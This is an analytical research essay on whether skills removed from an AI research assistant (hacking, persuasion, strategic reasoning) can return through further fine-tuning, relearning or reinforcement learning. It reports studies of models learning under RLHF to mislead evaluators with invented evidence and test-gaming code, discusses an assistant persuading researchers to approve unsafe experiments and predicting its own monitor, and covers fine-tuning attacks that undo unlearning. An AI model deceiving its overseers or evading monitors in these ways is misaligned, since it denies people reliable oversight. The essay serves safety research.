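A laboratory that removes a hazardous skill from its research assistant will usually want to keep training the assistant, and that training could bring the skill back in three ways. If the removal only hid the skill, almost any further training might uncover it. If the new data contains related material, the assistant might relearn the skill. And if the skill helps with the assistant's tasks, reinforcement learning could reward the assistant for rediscovering it. A model whose training data was filtered well has no hidden skill to uncover, but it could still regain the skill in the other two ways.

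### Training that uncovers a hidden skill

Very little training can undo unlearning. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model unlearned with RMU on ten examples from RMU's retain set, which covers neighbouring subjects such as general biology but contains no hazardous material. They did the same with a model unlearned by negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats hazardous answers as examples to avoid, and with a model that had only learned to refuse. The original model answered 64.4% of the hazardous biology questions correctly.

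| Method | Score after treatment | Score after ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

The models must have kept the hazardous facts, because ten examples of ordinary biology cannot teach a model hundreds of them. RMU did no better than refusal training in this test. After training on a thousand examples, all three models fully recovered the hazardous knowledge.

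Training on different subjects has a similar effect. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned unlearned models on six ordinary tasks, including school mathematics problems and sorting news articles. RMU had reduced the score on hazardous questions to 32%, but the score averaged 58% during the fine-tuning, compared with 63% for a model that never underwent unlearning. A research assistant would certainly get some training in mathematics, and that alone could undo most of RMU's effect.

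It seems odd that training on mathematics can restore a model's unlearned knowledge of biology. One explanation, from *Erase or Hide?* (2025), is that unlearning trains some neurons to suppress the knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place. Later training on any subject may then disturb those neurons and let the knowledge return.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, offer another explanation, based on the form of sentences. They made a model that knew facts about 200 invented authors unlearn ten of them. They then retrained it either on other facts about those ten authors or on questions about different authors' names, worded like the questions about the deleted names. In one comparison, the other facts restored none of the deleted names, but the similarly worded questions restored them after a few updates. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrase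 that introduced each answer, and the names returned when retraining restored that phrase.

This contradicts *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark on which training on text closer in subject to the deleted material restored more of it. Yoon and colleagues point out that the closer texts were also longer, so the models had more training on them. When they gave every text the same number of training steps, most of the difference disappeared. Even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much knowledge of Harry Potter as passages about Harry Potter did.

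If form matters this much, training an assistant on ordinary code could bring back hacking skills it has unlearned, because exploits look much like other code. Nobody seems to have tested this. Yoon and colleagues worked mainly with invented facts taught to the model in fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that facts learned this way can behave differently from those learned in pretraining.

### Do newer methods resist?

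Several newer methods resist this kind of benign relearning, at least in small tests. Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, and after enough unlearning the names no longer came back.

Wang and colleagues instead prepare the model for later training. Their method, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), adds a penalty to the ordinary unlearning loss:

$$L = L_{\text{unlearn}} + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial\, \ell(w \circ \theta;\, D)}{\partial w} \bigg|_{w=1} \right)^2$$

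Here $\ell$ is the model's loss on an ordinary dataset $D$, such as school mathematics, $w$ is a single number that scales the model's output, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is large if a slight change in $w$ would change this loss. Unlearning therefore favours weights that later training on $D$ is likely to change less. With ILU added to RMU, the score on hazardous questions averaged 35% during the six kinds of fine-tuning, compared with 58% for RMU alone. Using only mathematics as $D$ also protected the model during the other five tasks. Protection was weaker when the new data was hazardous. Fine-tuning on 60 examples from the forget set raised the score from 32% to 46%.

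RepSelect looks even stronger. In a further test by Sondej and colleagues, it reduced the probability that an 8-billion-parameter model assigned to hazardous biology answers from 16.0% to 2.0%. Ten training passes through 282 ordinary web documents on biology raised the probability only to 2.1%, and training on Wikipedia text had no effect.

Some methods that resist relearning also weaken the model's other abilities. *SAUL* (2026) compares several methods at settings where they remove the targeted knowledge about equally well. The model scored 41% on MMLU after one method built to resist relearning, and about 54% after the others.

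All these tests used far less training than a laboratory would give a research assistant. They make it reasonable to expect removed skills to stay removed after a little harmless fine-tuning, but results from training on 282 documents are little evidence of what would happen after months of practice at coding and running experiments.

### Relearning from the research data

An assistant that has truly lost a skill could still learn it again from security papers, transcripts of negotiation experiments or discussions of how an AI might deceive its overseers. Whether it would meet enough of this material is a matter of arithmetic, but the amounts have to be guessed. Suppose a laboratory trains its assistant once through the following data:

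- 10,000 alignment papers of 15,000 tokens each, or 150 million tokens in all;
- one billion tokens of code;
- one billion tokens of logs from experiments and from the assistant's own work.

The table assumes what share of each would teach a hazardous skill.

| Material | Papers | Code | Logs | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.5 million |
| Negotiation and persuasion | 0.5% | None | 0.1% | 1.75 million |
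| Strategy against an opponent | 5% | None | 0.5% | 12.5 million |

Published figures for how much text is needed to restore filtered knowledge vary widely. Glarou and Jaggi's larger document-filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens to catch up on medical text, and their DETER model needed 2.09 million. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens in their attack on models filtered for hazardous biology. The assumed security text is 35 times the first figure, 1.7 times the second and about 1% of the third.

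The comparison also assumes that hacking, persuasion and strategy take as much text to relearn as medicine or biology, although nobody has measured this. It leaves out the two billion tokens of other material mixed in, which might slow relearning, and it equates predicting text about a skill with having it. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also far smaller than a research assistant. Text in the assistant's prompt doesn't count towards relearning, because reading it leaves the weights unchanged, but it would count if the laboratory later trained on transcripts of the assistant's work.

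The published figures differ by a factor of about 3,000, so the estimate cannot show that a skill would return. It does show that even a small amount of hazardous material might matter. A laboratory would have to keep security text to about one token in every 21,500 of this research data to stay below the lowest figure. Running a filter over the data again could narrowly achieve this. If it caught 98% of the security text, as O'Brien and colleagues' word list did with hazardous biology, about 70,000 tokens would remain. Strategy and persuasion would be much harder to filter out.

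A model may also infer missing facts from data that contains none of them. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies models that store facts as links between things in a network. Even models trained from scratch without certain facts inferred some of them after an update that also left them out. These models are much simpler than language models, but the result is another reason to compare an unlearned model with one that never had the skill.

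### Rediscovery under reinforcement learning

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains an unlearned or filtered model by reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics or research tasks and then measures the removed skill. This is the most serious gap in the evidence, because reinforcement learning is a normal way to make an assistant better at these tasks.

Most studies that combine reinforcement learning with unlearning don't test whether removed skills return with further training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), for example, uses reinforcement learning to remove information, rewarding a model for answers that don't contain it.

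In principle, reinforcement learning can revive a skill only if the model sometimes uses it and gets a better score when it does. A common version generates a group of answers to the same question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, there is nothing to strengthen. But a very low rate of success may be enough. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

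$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a model succeeds at a skill once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts and is almost certain to in ten thousand. Reinforcement learning can then make those successes more common. An unlearned model that fails an ordinary test may therefore still have enough of the skill for this training to build on.

The closest experiment gave models feedback but didn't train them on it. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, used unlearning to suppress 20 famous algorithms, one at a time, in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They then gave the models programming problems that required the suppressed algorithm to meet a time limit. Each model could run code, submit solutions and get comments on its failures from a copy of itself.

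Without hints, 11 of the 20 algorithms were recovered by at least one model. No model recovered the other nine, although the two that reasoned at length had solved almost all the problems before unlearning. The models recovered simple algorithms much more easily than complicated ones. With step-by-step hints, the two models that reasoned at length recovered all 20 at least once, so a removed skill could return quickly if the assistant found a good manual.

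Zhao and colleagues also tested one model without the comments. It still recovered 10 of the 20 algorithms, but its average success rate fell from 30% to 20.5%. The comments made the model more reliable at algorithms it could already find, but didn't help it find new ones. Reinforcement learning might do more, because it changes the model's weights. One model rediscovered Prim's algorithm, a way to connect a set of points with the shortest total length of links, in only 3.1% of its attempts, and reinforcement learning would strengthen the behavior behind those few successes.

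The experiment could overstate or understate how well a research assistant would reinvent what was removed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning may have left some of the knowledge in place, so the models may have remembered algorithms that they seemed to reinvent. But their models were also much weaker than a current research assistant, which could try more ideas and test them better.

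Evidence from large models suggests that removed skills may return, but it is not conclusive. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 5 both became much better at hacking than their predecessors without targeted cyber training, but neither company had first removed the skill. A direct test would be to give the same coding practice to an ordinary model, a model that had unlearned hacking, and a model whose training data had been filtered from the start, and measure hacking in all three at regular intervals.

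### Testing, removing last and freezing

A laboratory could test for the removed skill after every stage of training. These tests are cheap. A run on AISI's Zero Energy network typically cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so ten runs after each of five stages would cost $8,400. But an ordinary test can miss a hidden skill, so the laboratory would also have to run a relearning test on a copy of the assistant. If the skill returned, the copy would have the hacking ability the laboratory was trying to avoid, and the laboratory would have to keep it secure. If testing showed that the skill had regrown during training, the laboratory would still have to decide whether to discard the latest training or remove the skill again.

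Removing the skill after research training prevents that training from restoring it. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) follows this order in mathematics, applying 50 steps of unlearning after reinforcement learning. The removal can require little computing, since a RepSelect run takes only minutes. The larger drawback is that the assistant has the skill throughout its research training, while it is already running code on the laboratory's machines. Unlearning may also damage what the training has just taught, and the laboratory would have to repeat the removal and the tests after every update. A laboratory could also filter the pretraining data first, then use unlearning at the end to remove whatever had returned.

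A laboratory that expects to update its assistant often could spend more computing time on an unlearning method that anticipates further training. Wang and colleagues timed three unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. NPO took 15 minutes, and NPO with ILU took about two hours. TAR, which simulates attempts to undo the removal, took more than five days and resisted ordinary fine-tuning no better than NPO with ILU.

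The laboratory could also stop training once it has removed the skill, and use the frozen model as its assistant. Training could then not bring the skill back, but the assistant would learn about new methods only from its prompt and would soon fall behind newer models. If it kept notes between sessions, it could still build up a hacking manual in them. The laboratory would give up much less by continuing to train and keeping a frozen copy only as a backup. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If a skill returns, the laboratory can go back to the copy and lose only the training it has done since saving it.

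## Does training on human approval put persuasion back?

Reinforcement learning revives a removed skill only if using the skill improves the model's score. When the score depends on people's approval, persuasion almost always improves it. Many developers train assistants this way through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward model that predicts people's ratings. A laboratory could therefore filter all the persuasive text it can recognise out of the pretraining data, then use RLHF and reward its assistant for learning to persuade again.

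### Being right and seeming right

Suppose a researcher reviews an assistant's results and approves or rejects each one. The share she approves is

$$A = q\,r + (1-q)\,w$$

- $q$ is the quality of the research, meaning the share of results that are right.
- $r$ is the chance that she approves a right result.
- $w$ is the chance that she approves a wrong one.

A clear explanation should raise $r$ and lower $w$, because it makes both good work and mistakes easier to see. A misleading explanation raises $w$.

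Suppose half the results are right, and the researcher approves 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones ($w = 0.3$). Research is hard to improve, so more training could make only two more results in every hundred right. Confident prose is easier to learn, so the same amount of training could instead raise $w$ to 0.5.

| | Results that are right | Wrong results approved | All results approved | Approved results that are right |
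|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 60% | 75% |
| Better research | 52% | 30% | 61.2% | 76% |
| More convincing presentation | 50% | 50% | 70% | 64% |

Better presentation raises approval about eight times as much as better research does, so training will mostly improve presentation. Training also weakens the incentive to do good research, because each extra right result adds $r - w$ to approval, and this falls from 0.6 to 0.4 as wrong results become more convincing.

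If the same training could make 20 more of every hundred results correct, approval would reach 72% and training would favor better research over persuasion. How much approval training encourages persuasion therefore depends on how hard the task is and how well the reviewer can check the work.

Real raters do reward some things other than quality. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also says that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

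An assistant that has learned to please may also give up a correct result when a researcher questions it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models treated a request to reconsider as evidence that their first answer was wrong. To the researcher, this looks the same as correcting a real mistake. RLHF would explain the behaviour, but confirming that would require access to the models' internals, which the experiments did not have.

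### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether approval training teaches models to mislead people when nobody intends it to. They used two small models of the time, each with about 7 billion parameters.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, who included teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests.

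Wen and colleagues tried two reward models on the reading task, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on the public's preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because the students mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers judged correct |
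|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, so nearly all of the extra approval came from $w$. The evaluators had not become careless, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

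The trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. They also wrote tangled programs that passed the tests a student was likely to think of. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed at least one of the evaluators' tests.

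### A dispute about the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found that the reading experiment gave the model little chance of being right. The training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward arguments only for sounding good.

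Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and fixed these problems. They gave both models the whole passage, used the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain models in the other two settings, though they found that the programming experiment had also cut off about a third of its prompts. Wen and colleagues told them that the omission was deliberate, because real evaluators often lack time to check a long text.

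$q$ was almost impossible to raise in the original reading experiment and easy to raise in the corrected one. The original figures therefore probably exaggerate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. Alignment research includes questions that an experiment can settle, which resemble the corrected version, and conceptual proposals that neither the assistant nor its reviewer can verify, which are closer to the original. Nobody appears to have repeated the human evaluations with a current model.

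The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and point out that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. A laboratory would take the same risk if it trained its assistant on its researchers' ratings of their daily conversations with it.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Removing persuasion requires knowing what it consists of. The largest study of this is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 models that tried to change their minds about a political issue. The researchers measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation.

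| Change to the model or its instructions | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.59 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| OpenAI's later post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.43 |

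The researchers trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, then used it to choose between Llama 3.1 8B's replies. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Fine-tuning on 9,000 successful conversations made no reliable difference. Choosing between replies left Llama's weights unchanged, so it must already have been producing the more persuasive replies some of the time. Reinforcement learning could make it produce them routinely.

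The GPT-4o comparison suggests that ordinary commercial training can make a model more persuasive. OpenAI's March 2025 version was much more persuasive than the August 2024 one, though the two were thought to be the same size. The share of its claims that were accurate was also 12.5 percentage points lower. The training details are not public, so training on human approval is only one possible cause.

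The more persuasive models mostly made more factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between conditions. Telling a model to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

The added claims were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the errors don't seem to be what persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to fabricate information, and it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

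### Debaters and canvassers

Newer models have beaten expert persuaders, at least in writing. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Forty-three then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, the AI still moved opinions by 4.1 points more than they did.

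The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to the debaters' writing speed and message length. It normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limit, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with a conversation about something else. Canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven years raised donations by 6.6 pence.

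Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But to get one unsafe experiment approved, an assistant needs to persuade someone only briefly, and it talks to the same researchers every day. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations strengthen the effect. The participants were also strangers discussing politics or charity, and a researcher may be harder to persuade about her own subject.

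Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong. They also felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, just as they did from accurate ones.

A laboratory could use these results to restrict persuasion without changing the model. It could let the assistant write long reports on its experiments but cap the length and speed of any message that asks a person to approve something. These limits should reduce its research ability only slightly.

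### What is there to delete?

If persuasion consists largely of stating relevant facts quickly, removing it would also remove much of the assistant's ability to explain its results. A more sensible target is manipulation, which deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and the other person's autonomy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes it from rational persuasion, which appeals to reasons and evidence and is open about its goals.

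That definition depends partly on intentions, which are hard to measure in a model. A laboratory could instead measure $r$ and $w$ by giving reviewers results it already knows to be right or wrong. Suppose an assistant's explanations lead reviewers to approve 95% of right results instead of 90%, and 20% of wrong ones instead of 30%. The gap between the two approval rates widens from 60 points to 75, so the explanations help people judge. If approval of wrong results rises and the gap narrows, the explanations mislead people, whatever the assistant intended.

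This measurement would show developers what to keep and what to remove, but not how to remove it. No published experiment appears to have unlearned manipulation while preserving the ability to explain. The closest experiment is RepSelect's removal of sycophancy.

Steering a model away from manipulation would require finding something inside it that corresponds to manipulation. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that reads a model's activations. The method had been nearly perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it was little better than guessing on models that had learned through RLHF to mislead people. Developers may therefore find it easier to detect manipulation they have planted than manipulation that arises in ordinary training.

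Another approach is to make the target harder to persuade. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models could change another model's opinions. Each succeeded in at least 82% of its attempts. The researchers then trained two target models to resist persuasion, first on 9,566 records of human behaviour and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for holding their position. After this training, persuaders shifted the smaller model's opinions by 62% less on average and the larger model's by 49% less, and neither target lost general ability.

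This could help a laboratory that uses AI monitors to review its assistant's requests. But Liu and colleagues rewarded the target for keeping strong opinions, not for telling good arguments from bad ones. A monitor trained this way might also reject a correct explanation of why an experiment is safe, so the training could lower $r$ as well as $w$.

### Rewarding work that a machine can check

Developers can avoid the approval signal wherever the work can be checked without relying on a person's opinion. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests, and a second experiment can confirm or contradict the first. If the check is perfect, the reward depends only on $q$, so a more convincing presentation doesn't increase it.

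As a comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their answers were correct. Accuracy improved, and when the models were wrong, they misled people far less often.

An incomplete check can still teach a model to mislead. The programming reward in their main experiment was also automatic, but it used only two simple tests per problem, while the benchmark had 34 on average. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but were hard for people to read. If a laboratory rewarded its assistant for improving a single safety score, the assistant could similarly learn to produce experiments that look successful but are hard to inspect.

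Checked rewards also don't remove whatever persuasive skill the model acquired in pretraining. They only make training less likely to strengthen it. Some work, such as judging whether an experiment was worth running, has no such check, so the laboratory must either use people's judgments or leave the assistant untrained on it.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Prover-verifier training tries to make honest work easier to judge. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. Developers can also train a prover to write wrong solutions that fool the verifier, so the verifier can practice catching them. The aim is to raise $r$ and lower $w$ together.

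*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) applied the method to grade-school mathematics and found that training for checkable solutions, meant to be easier for people to follow, gave lower accuracy than training for correct answers alone. The method also relied on known answers, which open research problems lack.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose splitting the work between two models to avoid this loss. The first learns only to get the right answer. The second, the translator, then learns to rewrite the solution in a form that a weaker system can check, without changing the answer.

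With this division, the laboratory could also train the research model without ever rewarding it for convincing anyone, and could watch the translator for signs of manipulation. But the translator would have to be faithful. If it obscured a gap in the research model's reasoning, a reviewer would be more likely to miss it than if she had read the original.

### Debate

In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. Researchers reward persuasion deliberately, in the hope that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one. The title of a 2024 paper by Khan and colleagues, which Wen and colleagues cite, states this hope: *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Some judges in that research had a tool that checked whether a debater's quotations came from the text.

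The results with debaters and canvassers give some reason for doubt, since people moved towards whichever side made more claims and rarely noticed the false ones. But those people heard only one side. In a debate, an equally fast opponent can answer each claim, so neither side gains much from speed alone. A debater could still win with an error too subtle for its opponent to make clear to the judge. Wen and colleagues warn that most studies of AI help for human evaluators, including debate, have not tested it on such errors.

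Debate is also hard to combine with removing persuasive skill, because an assistant without that skill might lose a debate even when it was right. A laboratory that supervises its assistants through debate therefore has a reason to keep the skill in all of them. It could train separate models to debate and keep them away from the machines that run experiments, but the judges would still face the laboratory's most persuasive systems.

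## Can strategic reasoning be separated from planning research?

A research assistant that runs a project has to decide what to try first, what to try next and when to give up. Planning research means choosing these steps in a world that does not react to the plan. Strategic reasoning also involves choosing steps, but other agents, including the people who oversee the planner, react to the plan.

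Suppose a program has ten files, one of them contains a bug, and a checker has time to read five. If 90% of past bugs were in five particular files, she should read those, and she will find the bug 90% of the time. Now suppose a saboteur who knows her plan plants the bug. He will put it in one of the other five files, and she will never find it. She would do better to pick five files at random, which gives her a 50% chance of finding the bug wherever he puts it.

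A planner without an opponent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

where $s$ is a possible state of the world, $P(s)$ is its probability and $u$ is the value of the result. A strategist chooses the $a$ (which may be a random choice) that maximises

$$u(a,\,r(a))$$

where $r(a)$ is what the other agent does on seeing or predicting $a$. Both have to compare actions by their results, but only the strategist has to work out $r$. Removing strategic reasoning cleanly would mean removing the ability to work out $r$ and leaving the rest.

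### A month of interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study how neural networks work internally. Suppose an assistant has a month to find out how a small language model represents whether a statement is true.

| Week | Task | Does it need a model of other minds? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read earlier papers and choose a method | No |
| 1 | Collect true and false statements | No |
| 2 | Train a probe to tell them apart from the model's activations | No |
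| 2 | Find out why the probe fails on negated statements | No |
| 3 | Switch off parts of the network and measure what changes | No |
| 4 | Test the probe when the model has instructions to lie | Partly, of the model under study |
| 4 | Explain the results to other researchers | Yes, of the readers |
| 4 | Ask for more computing time | Yes, of the people who decide |

Five of the eight tasks need no model of other minds, and neither does putting them in order. If a two-hour test and a three-day test could each rule out an idea, the assistant should run the shorter one first, regardless of who is watching. People could easily take over the request for computing time. Writing the explanation does require a model of its readers, but only to predict what will confuse them.

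Strategic reasoning is harder to separate from planning research when the assistant tests whether the probe can catch lies. A small model that cannot recognise a test will not react to it, so it resembles the files with known odds. A more capable model might notice the test and behave differently, like the saboteur, and the assistant would then need to predict its reactions.

An article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, describes a limit that might allow this. Its "behaviorist genie" is an AI that developers keep from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models. The article lists deceiving and manipulating programmers among the dangers this limit might avoid. In the interpretability project, the approved class could include the small model and exclude the laboratory's staff. But many laboratories use language models to monitor other language models, so an assistant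 good at predicting how a language model reacts to a test may also be good at predicting its own monitor.

Sometimes a system adapts to an intervention without any planning. If a laboratory keeps retraining a model until a probe detects no lies, it may end up with a model whose lies the probe can't detect. The assistant has to predict this too, but it can do so by reasoning about selection, as a biologist does when predicting that bacteria will become resistant to a drug.

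### Games that improved mathematics

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that the two skills share underlying mechanisms. The researchers trained language models by having each play itself at three games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very small form of poker) and a simple negotiation game. One player's gain was always the other's loss, and the reward came only at the end of each game. Because the same model played both sides, its opponent improved as it did. Training lasted 400 steps, with 128 samples per step, and included no mathematics problems.

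The researchers then gave the models eight tests, six on mathematics and two on science and broad academic knowledge.

| Model | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 61.8% |

For the smallest model, poker alone produced most of the gain, raising the average to 43.4%. Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7%.

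The three models that gained most were base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Before self-play, the base model tested on games did worse than random play at tic-tac-toe and poker, so it may often have failed to give a legal move. Part of the improvement in mathematics could therefore come from learning to carry reasoning through to a usable answer. The two models with more training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points.

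Liu and colleagues considered a related worry, that rewards unconnected to good play can raise some base models' scores. Training against an opponent that moved at random did not help, and training against a fixed model helped less than self-play. The opponent's quality clearly mattered, which is hard to explain if the models were only learning to format their answers.

To see what had transferred, the researchers had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. Neither requires an opponent. A third label, "pattern recognition", covered skills as different as guessing that a poker player bluffs and noticing that a sum is always divisible by three. Most of what transferred therefore seems to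 be the ability to compare actions, which planners and strategists share, rather than the ability to predict an opponent.

One less comforting result from the games is that practice at a game without deception helped a model at a deception game nearly as much as practice at bargaining did. A model trained only on tic-tac-toe, which involves no hidden information or conversation, won 79.9% of its games of Truth and Deception against Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model trained on negotiation won 82.8%, and the untrained base model won 49.6%.

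Later work has found similar transfer with other training methods. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained models on games using guidance from a search through possible moves. Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate on unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. But the paper describes its support for transfer as conditional, and the larger Qwen3-8B was already close to the ceiling in mathematics in that comparison when it could reason before answering. *Stratagem* (2026) compared training on one game with training on several. Training on several did best on six of nine tests, with especially large gains in competition mathematics. Neither result shows that games would add much to a frontier model that has already practised reasoning extensively.

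### Does research practice make a better strategist?

The worry about research assistants is that skills learned from mathematics, code and experiments could transfer to outwitting people. Transfer from games to mathematics isn't dangerous in this way, and it could be useful to a laboratory.

SPIRAL tested only whether training on games improves other reasoning, but its results also hint at transfer in the other direction. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, an instruction-tuned model without the self-play training won an average of 57.6% of its games across six games. The base model won 18.7%, and the model trained on all three of SPIRAL's training games won 59.5%. Ordinary post-training was therefore associated with almost as much skill at these games as self-play was. Post-training normally covers far more than mathematics and code, so the results don't show which part helped. A cleaner test would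 train a base model only on problems with checkable answers and regularly measure how well it bluffs, bargains and predicts a monitor's behaviour.

Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, are closer to a measurement of $r$. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models that reason at length before answering with similar models that don't, on three such tests. HiToM asks what characters believe about each other's beliefs, up to four characters deep, in stories where some characters deceive others. ToMATO uses conversations between role-playing agents, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states.

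| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasons at length) | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 69.4% | 54.9% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 78.2% | 74.9% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 76.3% | 80.1% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

Reasoning models are much better at mathematics and code, but in this study they consistently outperformed other models only on ToMBench. OpenAI's o3 did worse on HiToM when it reasoned more, scoring 83.8% at the lowest reasoning setting and 69.3% at the highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that progress in formal reasoning does not fully transfer to social reasoning, and that social reasoning requires abilities of its own. If so, developers might be able to improve an assistant's research without improving its predictions of people to the same degree.

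The experiment may exaggerate the gap. Where they could, the researchers limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, or about 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so some may have hit the limit before they were finished. Making Qwen3-8B stop reasoning after 1,500 tokens and answer raised its score from 48.1% to 70.6%. That fits this explanation, but it also fits the researchers' view that long reasoning causes errors. Reasoning models did much better on HiToM without multiple-choice options, so part of their weakness came from how they handled that format. The title of *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) also suggests a more favourable view of reasoning.

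All nine models date from 2024 and 2025. Mythos 5, a much stronger model, may show the same separation, since it did poorly on Anthropic's tests of evading oversight. But it improved with extra prompting or training, which suggests that it had much of the ability and wasn't using it.

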